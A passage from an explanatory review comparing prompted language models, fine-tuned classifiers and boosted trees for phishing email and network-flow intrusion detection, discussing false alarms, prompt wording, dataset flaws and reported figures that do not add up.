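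These figures are calculated from Lee's counts of right and wrong answers. The published table swaps accuracy and F1 for the last two models, which makes both models look more accurate than they were.

All four models caught at least 98% of the phishing emails, so their accuracy differed almost entirely because of false alarms. Mistral Large missed only five phishing emails but flagged more than two-thirds of the legitimate ones. A program that labeled every email as phishing would have been 71% accurate on this set, nine points below Mistral Large. Mistral Large was also the largest of the four, with 123 billion parameters (the internal values a model learns in training), so size alone was a poor guide to accuracy.

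Very small models can fail at a more basic step. Eilertsen and colleagues gave four models only the subject and body of 100 emails. With a simple zero-shot prompt, GPT-4o-mini was right on 97%, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 96% and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 90%. Qwen 7B was right on only 44%. Its score fell to 2% when the researchers added examples to the prompt, and was zero in two later experiments with examples.

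In some tasks, Qwen did not follow the required output format, and Eilertsen and colleagues counted those replies as wrong, so a score of zero does not mean that it misjudged every email. Formatting errors were less severe in the better models, but they still left Phi-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku without a justification on up to a third of the emails.

Examples did not reliably help the other models either. In the simplest task, they left GPT-4o-mini at 97%, raised Phi-4 from 90% to 92% and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku from 96% to 92%. The test used 100 emails, so these changes reflect only a few answers and could be due to chance.

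The researchers also asked the models whether the sender of each phishing email wanted the reader to open an attachment, follow a link, or continue by phone or some other service. The three better models chose the right category for 77% to 95% of the emails. An analyst could use that answer to decide what to check first, such as whether anyone had clicked the link.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

A fine-tuned classifier tends to do best on mail that resembles its training set. Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, trained several classifiers on real emails. The five larger models they used for comparison were about 99% accurate on other real emails, but 87% to 93% accurate on emails written by language models. With training on both kinds, accuracy on mixed mail was 96% to 99%.

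Phishing also changes over time. In *AURA*, Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026) combined a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with a separate classifier for links. The combined system's F1 fell from 0.979 on phishing from 2017 to 0.925 on phishing from 2025. The legitimate emails came from the same archive throughout, so the decline probably reflects changes in the phishing.

Neither of these studies includes a prompted model. The closest to a direct comparison is on the PhishFuzzer dataset, where AURA reached an F1 of 0.976 after training on part of the data. Berjawi and colleagues treated spam and phishing as a single class. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers based on subject and body were grouped the same way, the model would miss about a third of that class, and nearly all of the missed emails would be spam that it called valid.

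That is a large advantage for the trained classifier, but mainly in knowing what this dataset counts as spam. AURA had thousands of examples to learn from, while Gemini had none. Berjawi and colleagues also do not say whether they kept all seven versions of an email together when they split the data. If they did not, the test included rewordings of emails from the training set.

A team that downloads a ready-made classifier may lose this advantage. Shang et al. ran two public BERT-type classifiers on 29,142 emails without retraining them, and the classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.937 and 0.858. SpamBayes, a much older word-based filter, scored 0.958 on the same emails.

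Fine-tuning best suits a team with many recent, correctly labelled emails of its own. A fine-tuned model can also be very cheap to run. The compact classifier that Eskandarian and colleagues designed was 97% accurate on mixed mail and about six times as fast as ModernBERT, one of the larger models. Prompting suits a team without such data, or one that wants a written explanation with each verdict. It can also be cheap at low volumes. Eilertsen and colleagues paid one to three cents to run 100 emails through a commercial model.

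### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

Lee's 97.2%, Eilertsen and colleagues' 97% and Gemini's 0.958 on PhishFuzzer are not directly comparable. Even the inputs differ, since some tests supply only the email's text while others add senders and links.

Many tests also reuse the same emails, which have been online for years and may be in the models' training data. Eilertsen and colleagues saw signs of this when models recognised messages from Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails are a standard source of legitimate mail. They removed emails that named the company or its products. In the PhishFuzzer test, Qwen did worse on original emails from private inboxes than on public ones. Toth and colleagues take this as a sign that the public ones were in its training data. The private emails may also have been harder, since some came from companies' phishing exercises.

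Accuracy depends on the proportion of phishing emails in the test set, even if the model's error rates stay the same. On a set with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, Mistral Large's error rates from Lee's test would give an accuracy of 66% instead of 80.5%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy would barely change, at 96.6%. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on this proportion, so they are safer to compare, but they still depend on which emails the researchers chose.

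Test results can depend heavily on where the legitimate mail comes from. Shang et al.'s detector, which is not a language model, wrongly flagged 0.3% of the Enron emails and 11% of the legitimate emails from SpamAssassin. If it had been tested only on Enron, it would have seemed to raise almost no false alarms. Researchers also often take phishing from one collection and legitimate mail from another. A trained classifier can then score well by recognising the age or formatting of a collection, without learning much about phishing.

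Some labels are wrong as well. Lee found emails marked as phishing that asked for no personal information and showed no urgency. They may have been harmless, or they may have contained malicious links that were lost in conversion to plain text. In the PhishFuzzer test with full input, there was only one supposed phishing email for which Gemini called all seven versions valid. Toth and colleagues found that the original was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They corrected the published dataset but kept the old label in their experiment, so Gemini's score still counts those seven correct answers as errors.

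## Which emails are misjudged

In many tests, prompted language models flag too much legitimate email but miss little phishing. The balance depends on the model, the prompt and the emails, and some combinations err mostly by missing phishing. Legitimate emails that are urgent or impersonal often cause false alarms, and the phishing that models miss tends to look like ordinary business email.

### Too suspicious, with exceptions

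*JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) compared a system called Jev with three language models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick. All four caught between 92% and 98% of the phishing, but only 65% to 71% of the emails they flagged were phishing. Jev scored best, but its scores still imply that it flagged about 38% of the legitimate emails. The models in Lee's comparison and the Data61 email assistant also tended to flag legitimate emails as phishing.

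Other tests found the opposite. Given only the subject and body of emails in PhishFuzzer, Qwen-2.5-72B flagged 29 valid emails (about 0.4%) as phishing but passed more than a thousand phishing emails as valid. Toth and colleagues found 43 original phishing emails for which Qwen called all seven versions valid, so rewording them did not change the classification. Adding the sender, links and attachment names cut the number of such emails by more than half.

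Litvak's results also don't fit the usual description. When results are averaged over the six general prompts, eight of the 11 models misclassified a larger share of phishing emails than of legitimate ones. Only GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models were more prone to false alarms.

The same detector's accuracy can also vary widely between email collections. *PiMRef* tested ChatSpamDetector, a published tool that prompts GPT-4 to look for impersonation and suspicious links. ChatSpamDetector caught all the phishing in PhishPot, 37% in a collection from 2015 to 2023, and 14% in SpearBot, a set of phishing emails written by a language model. It also flagged 9.9% of legitimate emails in a standard test collection. In a test on 9,369 emails from three researchers' mailboxes, only 6.85% of the emails it flagged were phishing, largely because real mailboxes contain so little phishing.

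### One collection, three prompts

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tests GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 with a framework called LLM-PEA. The models first classified 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails from a public collection. The prompt listed five things to look for: an urgent or manipulative tone, suspicious links or senders, requests for sensitive information, odd grammar or style, and a lack of professional structure. GPT-4o was 95% accurate, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%. The paper does not separate the errors into missed phishing emails and false alarms.

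A later test used 200 emails, 20 of them phishing, to resemble real mail more closely. It compared the structured prompt with a zero-shot prompt, which asked only for a label, and with a chain-of-thought prompt, which told the model to work through the evidence step by step before answering.

| Prompt | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | GPT-4o | 0.583 | 0.875 | 0.702 |
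| Structured | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.810 |
| Structured | Grok-3 | 0.343 | 0.975 | 0.460 |
| Zero-shot | GPT-4o | 0.760 | 1.000 | 0.864 |
| Zero-shot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.824 |
| Zero-shot | Grok-3 | 0.714 | 0.650 | 0.690 |
| Chain-of-thought | GPT-4o | 0.714 | 0.975 | 0.818 |
| Chain-of-thought | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.765 | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Chain-of-thought | Grok-3 | 0.690 | 0.725 | 0.635 |

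All three models had their lowest precision with the structured prompt, which included a list of warning signs. With it, Grok-3 flagged roughly 21% of the legitimate emails, and these made up about two-thirds of all the emails it flagged. With the zero-shot prompt, it flagged only about 3% of the legitimate emails but missed 7 of the 20 phishing emails. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar trade-off. It caught all 20 phishing emails with the structured prompt and 16 with the zero-shot prompt, which produced only three false alarms. GPT-4o did better on both measures without the list. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the rigid template limits the models' flexibility. A simpler explanation for Claude and Grok is that the list made them more suspicious.

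Some of the figures in this table cannot be right as described. Hasan and colleagues say each result comes from a single pass, and with 20 phishing emails, recall can only change in steps of 0.05. Recalls of 0.875, 0.975 and 0.725 would mean catching 17.5, 19.5 and 14.5 emails. The researchers left out replies they could not read, which might explain 0.875 (14 of 16, for example) but not the other two. Averaging two passes could produce all three. Two of Grok-3's F1 scores also do not match its precision and recall, which would give 0.51 instead of the reported 0.460 and 0.71 instead of 0.635. The large difference in Grok-3's precision probably holds despite these problems, but the smaller differences between prompts are too uncertain to use.

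### The same emails in other languages

Hasan and colleagues also had 200 emails translated from English into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Removing unusable ones left 170 legitimate and nine phishing emails in each language. All three models flagged more of the legitimate emails as phishing in translation than in English.

| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi | Mean of the translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
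| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% | 43.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had by far the lowest false-alarm rate in English, but GPT-4o had the lowest in every other language. Claude flagged four of the 170 legitimate emails in English and 52 in Bangla, a difference far too large to be chance. An organisation that chose a model from English results alone could therefore pick the wrong one for its staff.

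The test provides almost no information about how often the models miss phishing, because it includes only nine phishing emails. Each model caught eight or nine of them in every language, but a model that misses a quarter of all phishing could still catch all nine.

It is also unclear how much the languages themselves contribute to the false alarms. A translated English email can read awkwardly, and awkward wording is a common sign of phishing. Names and references that belong in an American company's mail may look out of place in Bangla. Emails that Bangla speakers wrote to each other would be a better test and could have a lower false-alarm rate.

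### What triggers a false alarm

In 2024, Mahendru and Pandit (2024), in *SecureNet*, examined the mistakes that language models made on public collections of emails, text messages, links and web pages. They used GPT-4 for most of the tests and Gemini 1.5 for a small set of synthetic messages. Each model had to explain its verdict, so they could see which details it had cited. Several kinds of legitimate message caused false alarms:

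- Some genuine requests had an urgent tone.
- Some messages had no personal greeting or signature.
- Some emails carried old dates, such as September 2002, which the model took as a sign that someone had copied an old template.
- Some links involved a brand that the model did not know or did not connect with the site. It took the name Rokuki for a false association with Roku, the television company.

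Old dates are mostly a problem for researchers, since a new email does not carry a date from 2002. Many tests use the same old collections, so some of the false alarms in their results might not occur in practice. The other triggers are common in real mail. For instance, a payroll department may send everyone in the company an urgent reminder that greets no one by name.

Mahendru and Pandit do not say how often each trigger occurred. They report that the models tended to give false alarms a phishing score of 8 or 9 out of 10 and misses a score of 0. A reader could not have told from the score that these answers were wrong.

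Prompts can make the same mistakes more likely. In their structured prompt, Hasan and colleagues told the models to look for urgency, and their chain-of-thought prompt also listed generic greetings. Both are reasonable signs of phishing, but they are also common in automated mail from banks, shops and employers.

A test in *PiMRef* suggests that an email's style strongly affects whether it is misjudged. The researchers had 500 legitimate emails rewritten in the style of polished, personal invitations while keeping each email's purpose. The GPT-4 detector flagged 0.6% of the rewritten emails, compared with 9.9% of the collection they came from. Rewriting may also have removed broken formatting and other oddities, so tone alone may not explain the improvement.

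Marketing emails are another likely source of false alarms, since advertisers and phishers both write "act now" and "limited time". *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* (2026) reports this problem in a conventional classifier, not a language model. Recent language models seem to handle advertising better. On PhishFuzzer, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 434 spam emails (about 6% of the spam) as phishing when given only the subject and body.

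Legitimate organisations also send email from unexpected addresses. The *PiMRef* detector, which compares the organisation an email claims to come from with the sender's domain, flagged an American tax agency newsletter because a mailing service had sent it. It also flagged a Wall Street Journal email that came from the domain of its parent company, Dow Jones. A language model instructed to compare domains faces the same problem.

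These false alarms may be fairly easy to remove. The *PiMRef* detector flagged only 250 of 90,155 legitimate emails from older public collections, and ten senders accounted for 216 of them. Approving those ten addresses, each only for the organisation it represents, would remove 86% of the false alarms. Such a list would remove fewer of the false alarms caused by tone, because those can come from any sender.

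### Which phishing gets through

A model can misjudge an email from a look-alike domain even when it sees the sender's address. *PiMRef* gives the example of an email that claims to come from the Annual Conference on Human-Robot Interaction and has a sender address at humanrobot.com. GPT-4 might accept the address because it fits the name, but the conference uses humanrobotinteraction.org. To catch the mismatch, the model has to know the official domain or look it up.

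A model may describe an unfamiliar domain as trustworthy. In Litvak's test, GPT-4o-mini called a domain from a phishing email "established" without a registration record or other outside evidence. Models can also give too much weight to one reassuring detail. Mahendru and Pandit describe a phishing email in the form of a survey that let recipients opt out. The model treated the opt-out option as a good sign and neglected the sender's address.

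Plausible business requests are difficult for a related reason. Litvak's phishing set included 73 professionally written emails about matters such as contracts and client proposals, with no urgent language or bad grammar. In each one, the link led to the same domain as the sender's address. Models prompted to rely mainly on whether those domains matched caught 43% of these emails on average, compared with 85% of the other phishing emails. Among the 73, they caught 29% of the client proposals and 51% of the emails that shared a file.

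However, the models caught 81% of these emails when given a minimal prompt that did not mention domains. The instruction to compare domains seems to have made the models ignore other evidence. Litvak examined 281 longer replies that wrongly approved one of these emails, and 98% cited the matching domains as a reason. Some mentioned something odd about the link but approved the email anyway because the domains matched.

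Many phishing emails now have no link to compare. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* found that 47% of invoice-themed phishing emails in 2025 asked the recipient to make contact outside email, typically by phone, up from 7% in 2015. About 65% of the PDFs in the collection were invoices that impersonated a private company and asked for this kind of contact. Emails with PDFs also had much shorter messages than other phishing emails, so a model given only the message text may receive little more than a polite note about an attached invoice.

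That study describes what attackers send but does not test whether models catch it. Every phishing email in Litvak's test contained a malicious link, so its recall figures do not measure how well the same models would catch a fake invoice with a phone number and no link.

Attackers can also alter an email to mislead a model. In Hasan and colleagues' tests, this worked in 0% to 13% of attempts, depending on the model and the method.

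### How wording changes the balance

An early test on links showed how much the choice of prompt can affect the results. In 2023, researchers at the security company Kaspersky gave GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, 2,322 phishing links and 2,943 safe ones. *Can ChatGPT detect phishing links?*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, reports the results for two prompts.

| Question | Phishing links caught | Safe links flagged |
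|---|---|---|
| Does this link lead to a phishing website? | 87.2% | 23.2% |
| Is this link safe to visit? | 93.8% | 64.3% |

The researchers expected the second question to make the model flag fewer links, because it did not mention phishing. Instead, the model rejected 1,210 safe links that it had passed the first time, and only two changed the other way. The prompts also differed in the role they gave the model and the answer format they requested, so the question may not explain the whole change. The researchers suggest that "safe" may be vaguer than "phishing". A model might reasonably not label an unfamiliar site safe even when it finds no sign of phishing.

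When the same prompt was run twice on 200 links, the model's verdict changed for 4.5% of them. Some of its explanations also cited evidence it had no access to, such as a domain's registration date or the website's layout.

GPT-3.5-turbo is now very old, and a link provides much less evidence than a whole email. But wording still had a large effect in Litvak's 2026 test of 11 newer models. This table gives the average results for the six general prompts.

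| Prompt | What it told the model | Phishing missed | Legitimate email flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security first | Protect the user and err on the side of caution | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | Work through the inbox efficiently, separating safe links from phishing | 30% | 30% |
| Workplace context | Colleagues routinely share documents, so handle these emails smoothly | 37% | 32% |
| Helpful | Avoid blocking legitimate requests | 40% | 36% |
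| Minimal | Decide whether the user should click the link | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | Handle routine email without unnecessary delay | 55% | 26% |

A prompt's wording is a poor guide to how suspicious it will make a model. Asking for caution or speed had roughly the expected effect, but the other results are harder to predict. Models flagged more legitimate email with the "helpful" prompt, which told them not to block legitimate requests, than with the minimal prompt. The workplace prompt was worse than the balanced one on both measures.

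A prompt that works well with one model may be unusable with another, so a team that changes models needs to test its prompt again. Litvak tried to fix the domain-matching prompt by adding that a match does not guarantee safety and that the model may block an email for other reasons. GPT-4o-mini then caught 77% of the 73 business requests, up from 30%, and flagged 8% of legitimate emails. GPT-5.2 caught nearly all of the requests but flagged 36% of legitimate emails, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 68% of legitimate emails.

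### Giving the model the recipient's past email

Changing the prompt usually reduces either false alarms or misses but increases the other. Giving the model more evidence could reduce false alarms without causing more misses. Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar (2026) tested this with retrieval-augmented generation in *User-Centric Phishing Detection*.

The software first converts each of a user's past legitimate emails into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a new email arrives, the software converts it the same way and finds the five past emails whose numbers are most similar. It also sends the sender's domain and any links to VirusTotal. The model then receives the new email, the five old ones and a summary of the VirusTotal results.

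Al Barwani and colleagues tested four models on 250 legitimate emails from consenting participants' mailboxes and 250 phishing emails from public collections and internal security feeds.

| Model | False-alarm rate before | False-alarm rate after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.0% | 4.0% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.0% | 6.0% | 100% | 98% |
| Mistral Saba | 35.6% | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
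| Gemma 2 9B | 40.0% | 32.0% | 100% | 100% |

The extra evidence removed at least two-thirds of the false alarms for three of the models. Mistral Saba's false alarms fell from 89 to 25, and it missed no phishing emails. Gemma 2 improved much less and still flagged almost a third of the legitimate emails.

The researchers did not test the past emails and the VirusTotal results separately. If most of the benefit came from VirusTotal, a team could get most of it without the privacy concerns of storing and searching everyone's mail.

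The high recall is also less reassuring than it looks because the legitimate emails came from the users' own mailboxes, while much of the phishing came from public collections and was unrelated to them. The users' past emails would therefore resemble the legitimate messages more than the phishing. Phishing that imitates one of the recipient's real suppliers would be a harder test. In Dana's case, the software might find genuine invoices from Marlow Freight. These would help if the model detected that they came from a different domain, but they could also make the fake invoice look routine.

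Past email is least useful when none of it is relevant, as with a first message from a new customer, which a model might treat as suspicious. If an attacker took over Marlow Freight's real account, the message would match the history and come from a domain with a good reputation. Dana would then need to confirm the new bank details by calling a number she already had.

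## How a language model judges a network flow, and how often it is right

A flow record contains only measurements, with no sender, request or link for a language model to interpret. Small models that read these records without labelled examples often do no better than guessing. Computed warning signs, labelled examples and further training all help, but boosted trees are usually at least as accurate and thousands of times faster. The only system here that clearly beat boosted trees on a common dataset was an agent that ran code on the data and used trained classifiers as tools.

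### From flow record to verdict

The SSH connection in the earlier example of a flow record could come from a backup script or from an attacker with a stolen password. *From Flows to Words* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method that would turn this record into a verdict.

1. Choose the fields. The software keeps the protocol, the service, the final state of the connection, its duration and a few measures of volume and timing.
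2. Calculate and round. Thirty-five packets in 2.1 seconds is 16.7 packets per second. The byte ratio divides the 2,300 bytes sent by the 2,900 returned, after adding one to each to avoid dividing by zero, which gives 0.79.
3. Write the values as text, with a short name for each.
4. Add yes-or-no flags for suspicious patterns, and put them at the top of the prompt.
5. Restrict the reply to a fixed format that contains a verdict and a score from 0 to 1.
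6. Compare the score with a threshold.

If the connection also closed normally, the model might receive something like this:

```
Flags: one_sided=no, high_packet_rate=no, odd_ttl=no,
       odd_tcp_timing=no, rare_service_or_state=no, short_burst=no
Protocol tcp, service ssh, closed normally, duration 2.1 s,
16.7 packets/s, byte ratio 0.79
```

The TTL, or time to live, is a counter in each packet that drops by one at every router, so an unusual value can indicate forged or tunnelled traffic. Fixed rules set all six flags before the row reaches the model. The model therefore doesn't have to do the arithmetic, but someone has already decided which patterns count as suspicious.

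The reply might be:

```
{"prediction": "benign", "p_attack": 0.20}
```

A formal grammar blocks any output that would break this format, so the software can always read a verdict, but the grammar doesn't affect whether the verdict is right. The same reply marks this flow as harmless at a threshold of 0.5 and as an attack at 0.15, the threshold Rehman and colleagues used in one run. They tried different thresholds on a small labelled set, kept the one with the highest F1, and applied it to other flows.

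Researchers make these choices differently. In *Large Language Models in Wireless Application Design* (Zhang, Bin Sediq and colleagues, 2024), three models each chose ten of 84 fields, and all included the destination address. That is risky in a laboratory dataset, where a few machines may carry out or receive all the attacks, so the address can reveal whether a flow is an attack. *Evaluating large language models effectiveness for flow-based intrusion detection* (Mehavilla, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) removed addresses, ports and timestamps for this reason.

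The wording of the input also varies. Zhang and colleagues put the values into explanatory sentences and searched the reply for "yes" or "no". Mehavilla and colleagues left out the field names, so one rejected connection began "tcp - 0.398803 0 0 REJ". When they tried JSON with named fields, precision, recall and F1 each fell by about one percentage point. Their models had trained on thousands of rows and could learn what each position meant. A model that sees only one row in a prompt can't learn this, so it probably needs the names.

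### The UNSW-NB15 prompting study

Rehman and colleagues tested this method on UNSW-NB15 in October 2025, using small open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, compressed to fit on one modest graphics card. Some prompts gave the model only a brief role, while others added instructions on what to look for or one or two labelled examples.

With the simplest prompts, the models often gave every flow the same label. Qwen 2.5 3B without instructions and TinyLlama with instructions both scored exactly 45.5%, the score a program would get by always answering "benign" on a sample with 45.5% harmless flows. Mistral 7B's 9% accuracy and its F1 also fit a single repeated label, on a sample where that label was rarely right. These scores therefore reflect the mix of flows in each sample and show almost nothing about the models' ability to tell harmless flows from malicious ones.

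Flags, instructions and thresholds produced more varied answers.

| Set-up | Flows tested | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Harmless flows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions and flags | 200 | 78.5% | 85% | 29% |
| Qwen 3B, examples, flags and threshold | 1,000 | 69.6% | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, flags without a threshold | 2,000 | 50.4% | 34% | 30% |
| Qwen, threshold of 0.15 | 1,700 | 55.9% | 100% | 88% |
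| XGBoost, trained on labelled flows | 82,332 | 95.3% | 95% | Not reported |

The false-alarm rates in the second and third rows follow from the reported accuracy, precision and recall.

The best result came from the smallest test, which had only 200 flows. The 7B model caught 87 attacks and missed 15, and it passed 70 harmless flows and raised false alarms on the other 28. With a sample this small, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 72% and 84%.

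On 2,000 flows, a model of the same size with flags was right only half the time. Attacks made up about 55% of that sample, so answering "attack" every time would have been more accurate. Rehman and colleagues conclude that performance declines as the test gets larger, but the model judges each flow separately, so the size of the test should not affect its judgments. The drop is also too large to be due to chance. The prompts or settings probably differed between the two runs. If so, the 78.5% depended heavily on details of the set-up.

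Rehman and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.15 using 300 flows and tested it on the other 1,700. The model caught all 849 attacks but also flagged 750 of the 851 harmless flows. They describe this as a deliberate choice to favour recall, but the model's F1 was 0.69, and flagging every flow in this sample would have given 0.67. When a model's scores barely separate attacks from harmless traffic, choosing the threshold by F1 on a balanced sample tends to produce one that flags nearly every flow.

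XGBoost reached about 95% on the official test set, and a linear classifier reached 93%. Both were trained on 175,341 labelled flows, while the language models were given at most two examples. This makes the comparison uneven, but a team that already has labelled data would have little reason to choose one of these prompted models. The study also provides little evidence about larger models, and its small, roughly balanced samples contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does.

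### Larger models and a few labelled examples

Using a larger model did not help much on its own in 2024. *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* (Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B on single flow records without giving them examples. Each model's score was the average of the share of attacks it caught and the share of harmless flows it passed, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored 53% on a version of UNSW-NB15 and 51% on a version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, while Llama 3 scored 41% and 50%.

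Zhang and colleagues got much better results from GPT-4 in the same year, with accuracy above 95% when the prompt included ten labelled examples. The task may have been easier because their data contained only denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic and can produce extreme values, and because the chosen fields could include addresses. GPT-3.5 became less accurate when the prompt contained too many examples.

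Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026), in *Jev-IDS*, tested newer systems on a harder mix of attacks. One was Jev, the TypeSafe AI system that scored better than three language models in the phishing comparison described earlier. Jev returns probabilities for preset questions instead of writing text. The researchers asked it whether each flow was an attack and which of five traffic categories it belonged to. They compared it with Gemini 3.6 Flash and with a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote.

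The test used 2,000 flows from NSL-KDD, of which 874 were normal and 1,126 were attacks. Three hundred of the attacks were of types absent from the training data. Severo and colleagues varied the number of labelled flows each system had and repeated the test with three different sets of examples. Every system used a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Labelled flows available | F1 | Attacks caught | Unseen attack types caught | Harmless flows flagged |
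|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | None | 0.782 | 65% | 62% | 2% |
| Jev | 5 | 0.856 | 78% | 75% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | None | 0.867 | 80% | 69% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5 | 0.880 | 83% | 71% | 7% |
| Random forest | 5 | 0.748 | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Random forest | 40 | 0.865 | 95% | 91% | 32% |
| Random forest | Full training set | 0.765 | 63% | 26% | 2% |

The false-alarm rates here are also calculated from the published precision and recall, except those of Jev and the random forest with five examples, for which Severo and colleagues give approximate counts.

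Without examples, Gemini did far better than the earlier prompted models did on other datasets. It caught 80% of the attacks and flagged about 6% of the normal flows. The dataset may explain part of the difference. NSL-KDD has been public since 2009, so the model may have seen it or descriptions of it during training, and Severo and colleagues do not treat it as representative of current networks.

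Five examples helped Jev considerably, but adding more made little difference. With examples, Jev caught slightly more of the unseen attack types than Gemini, a difference that was statistically significant with five or ten examples but not with 20 or 40. Gemini remained better overall. The abstract and conclusion of *Jev-IDS* instead describe a 300-flow pilot in which Jev outperformed GPT-5.6 Luna. The larger test is better evidence, and it does not support a general claim that Jev is more accurate than a language model.

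With five labelled flows, the random forest caught every attack by flagging nearly everything. The fully trained forest flagged too few flows and missed attacks, but its poor result is partly due to the threshold. It scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen normal flow 96% of the time, about as often as Gemini or Jev did. With a lower threshold, it would have caught more attacks but raised more false alarms. Severo and colleagues did not include boosted trees, so this test cannot show that a prompted model beats the strongest conventional classifier.

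Jev's main advantages were price and speed. With five examples, it took about 0.3 seconds per flow and cost $74 per million flows, compared with 2.4 seconds and $1,651 for Gemini. Both models are too slow to check every flow on a busy network, and Severo and colleagues suggest using them for a second look at selected traffic.

### Rules learned from earlier mistakes

A prompt has room for only a few examples, so another approach is to store many lessons and retrieve the relevant ones for each flow. *SERA-IDS* (Islam and Dina, 2026) built a library of such lessons from a small model's mistakes.

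Llama 3.1 8B first classified 50,000 labelled flows. Whenever it was wrong, it received the correct label and wrote a rule that described the behaviour and named both the correct class and the one it had wrongly chosen. The rule also contained conditions taken from the misclassified flow. If that flow had an unusually long duration, for example, a condition might require a duration at least as long.

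Software then gave each rule a confidence score and kept the rules that scored at least 0.80. The score combined four signals, including a simulated reputation check and the rule's similarity to descriptions of known attack techniques. These signals came from a synthetic test environment, so they do not show how well the filter would work with real threat intelligence.

To classify a new flow, the software finds the 20 most similar rules and keeps the closest one for each class, up to five rules in total. It checks which of their conditions the flow meets and gives the results to the model, which makes the final choice.

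Islam and Dina tested this on two datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices, one with five classes and the other with ten. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare attacks count as much as common ones.

| Model | Five classes, no rules | Five classes, with rules | Ten classes, no rules | Ten classes, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 86.5% | 3.8% | 84.2% |
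| Phi-4 14B | 9.3% | 69.5% | 6.2% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.8% | 83.5% | 1.9% | 83.4% |

The rules supplied information that the models lacked. Llama wrote them, but they also worked for Phi-4 and Qwen. An earlier version of the system, which retrieved one lesson in ordinary prose, helped less in every case. With it, Phi-4 reached only 15.3% on the ten-class dataset. This suggests that models can apply exact numerical conditions more easily than prose, but the new system also retrieved more rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format.

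The method still needs plenty of labelled data. A team with 50,000 labelled flows could instead train boosted trees on them. Islam and Dina did not compare their method with boosted trees, or with a program that takes the class of the closest matching rule. Without the second comparison, it is hard to know how much the language model adds to the retrieval.

At least one pair of results also cannot have been calculated from the same set of answers. Phi-4's accuracy on the five-class dataset was 77.4%, but its average recall across the classes was 96.3%. At that accuracy, average recall could not exceed about 95.5%, even if all the errors fell in one class. Leaving unreadable replies out of one measure could produce this mismatch, but the published description contains no mention of this. The improvement is too large to be caused by this problem alone, but the exact scores need checking.

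### Models fine-tuned as flow classifiers

Fine-tuning on many labelled flows can bring a language model close to boosted trees. Mehavilla and colleagues at the University of Zaragoza compared three small language models with conventional classifiers on CIC IoT 2023, a dataset of traffic from 105 household and other connected devices. The classes they selected were harmless traffic, network scanning and two kinds of flooding attack, one from the Mirai botnet. They trained all the models on the same flows, using 10,000 per class in one round and 50,000 in another, and tested them on 10,000 per class.

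| Model | F1, trained on 10,000 per class | F1, trained on 50,000 per class | Flows per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.967 | 0.970 | 1,581,027 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 0.965 | 0.962 | 158 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 0.962 | 0.964 | 229 |
| Llama 3.2, about 1 billion parameters | 0.946 | 0.945 | 105 |

These scores are for classifying traffic as harmless or malicious, and the speeds are from the smaller training round. In that round, XGBoost missed 3.3% of malicious flows and flagged 1.7% of harmless ones, compared with 3.8% and 2.6% for GPT-Neo. XGBoost was slightly more accurate and about 10,000 times faster.

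These models seem to have learned about traffic mostly from the labelled flows rather than from their earlier training on text. When Mehavilla and colleagues trained GPT-2 from random starting values, its F1 was 0.958 with the smaller training set and 0.962 with the larger one, almost the same as the pretrained version's. Llama, the largest of the three models, scored lowest. All three received the same limited training, so Llama might have improved with more, but there is no sign here that knowledge of language helps a model classify flow records.

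The training method also matters. Houssel and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on up to 50,000 flows to prefer the correct written answer. Its recall, averaged across the two classes, was still only 52% on one dataset and 59% on the other. They found that this training changed the style of the model's answers more than its ability to recognise attacks.

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, also found that XGBoost and a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, performed almost equally well when training and test flows came from the same network. But on an unfamiliar network, RoBERTa flagged 78% of harmless flows.

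### Agents that run code on the data

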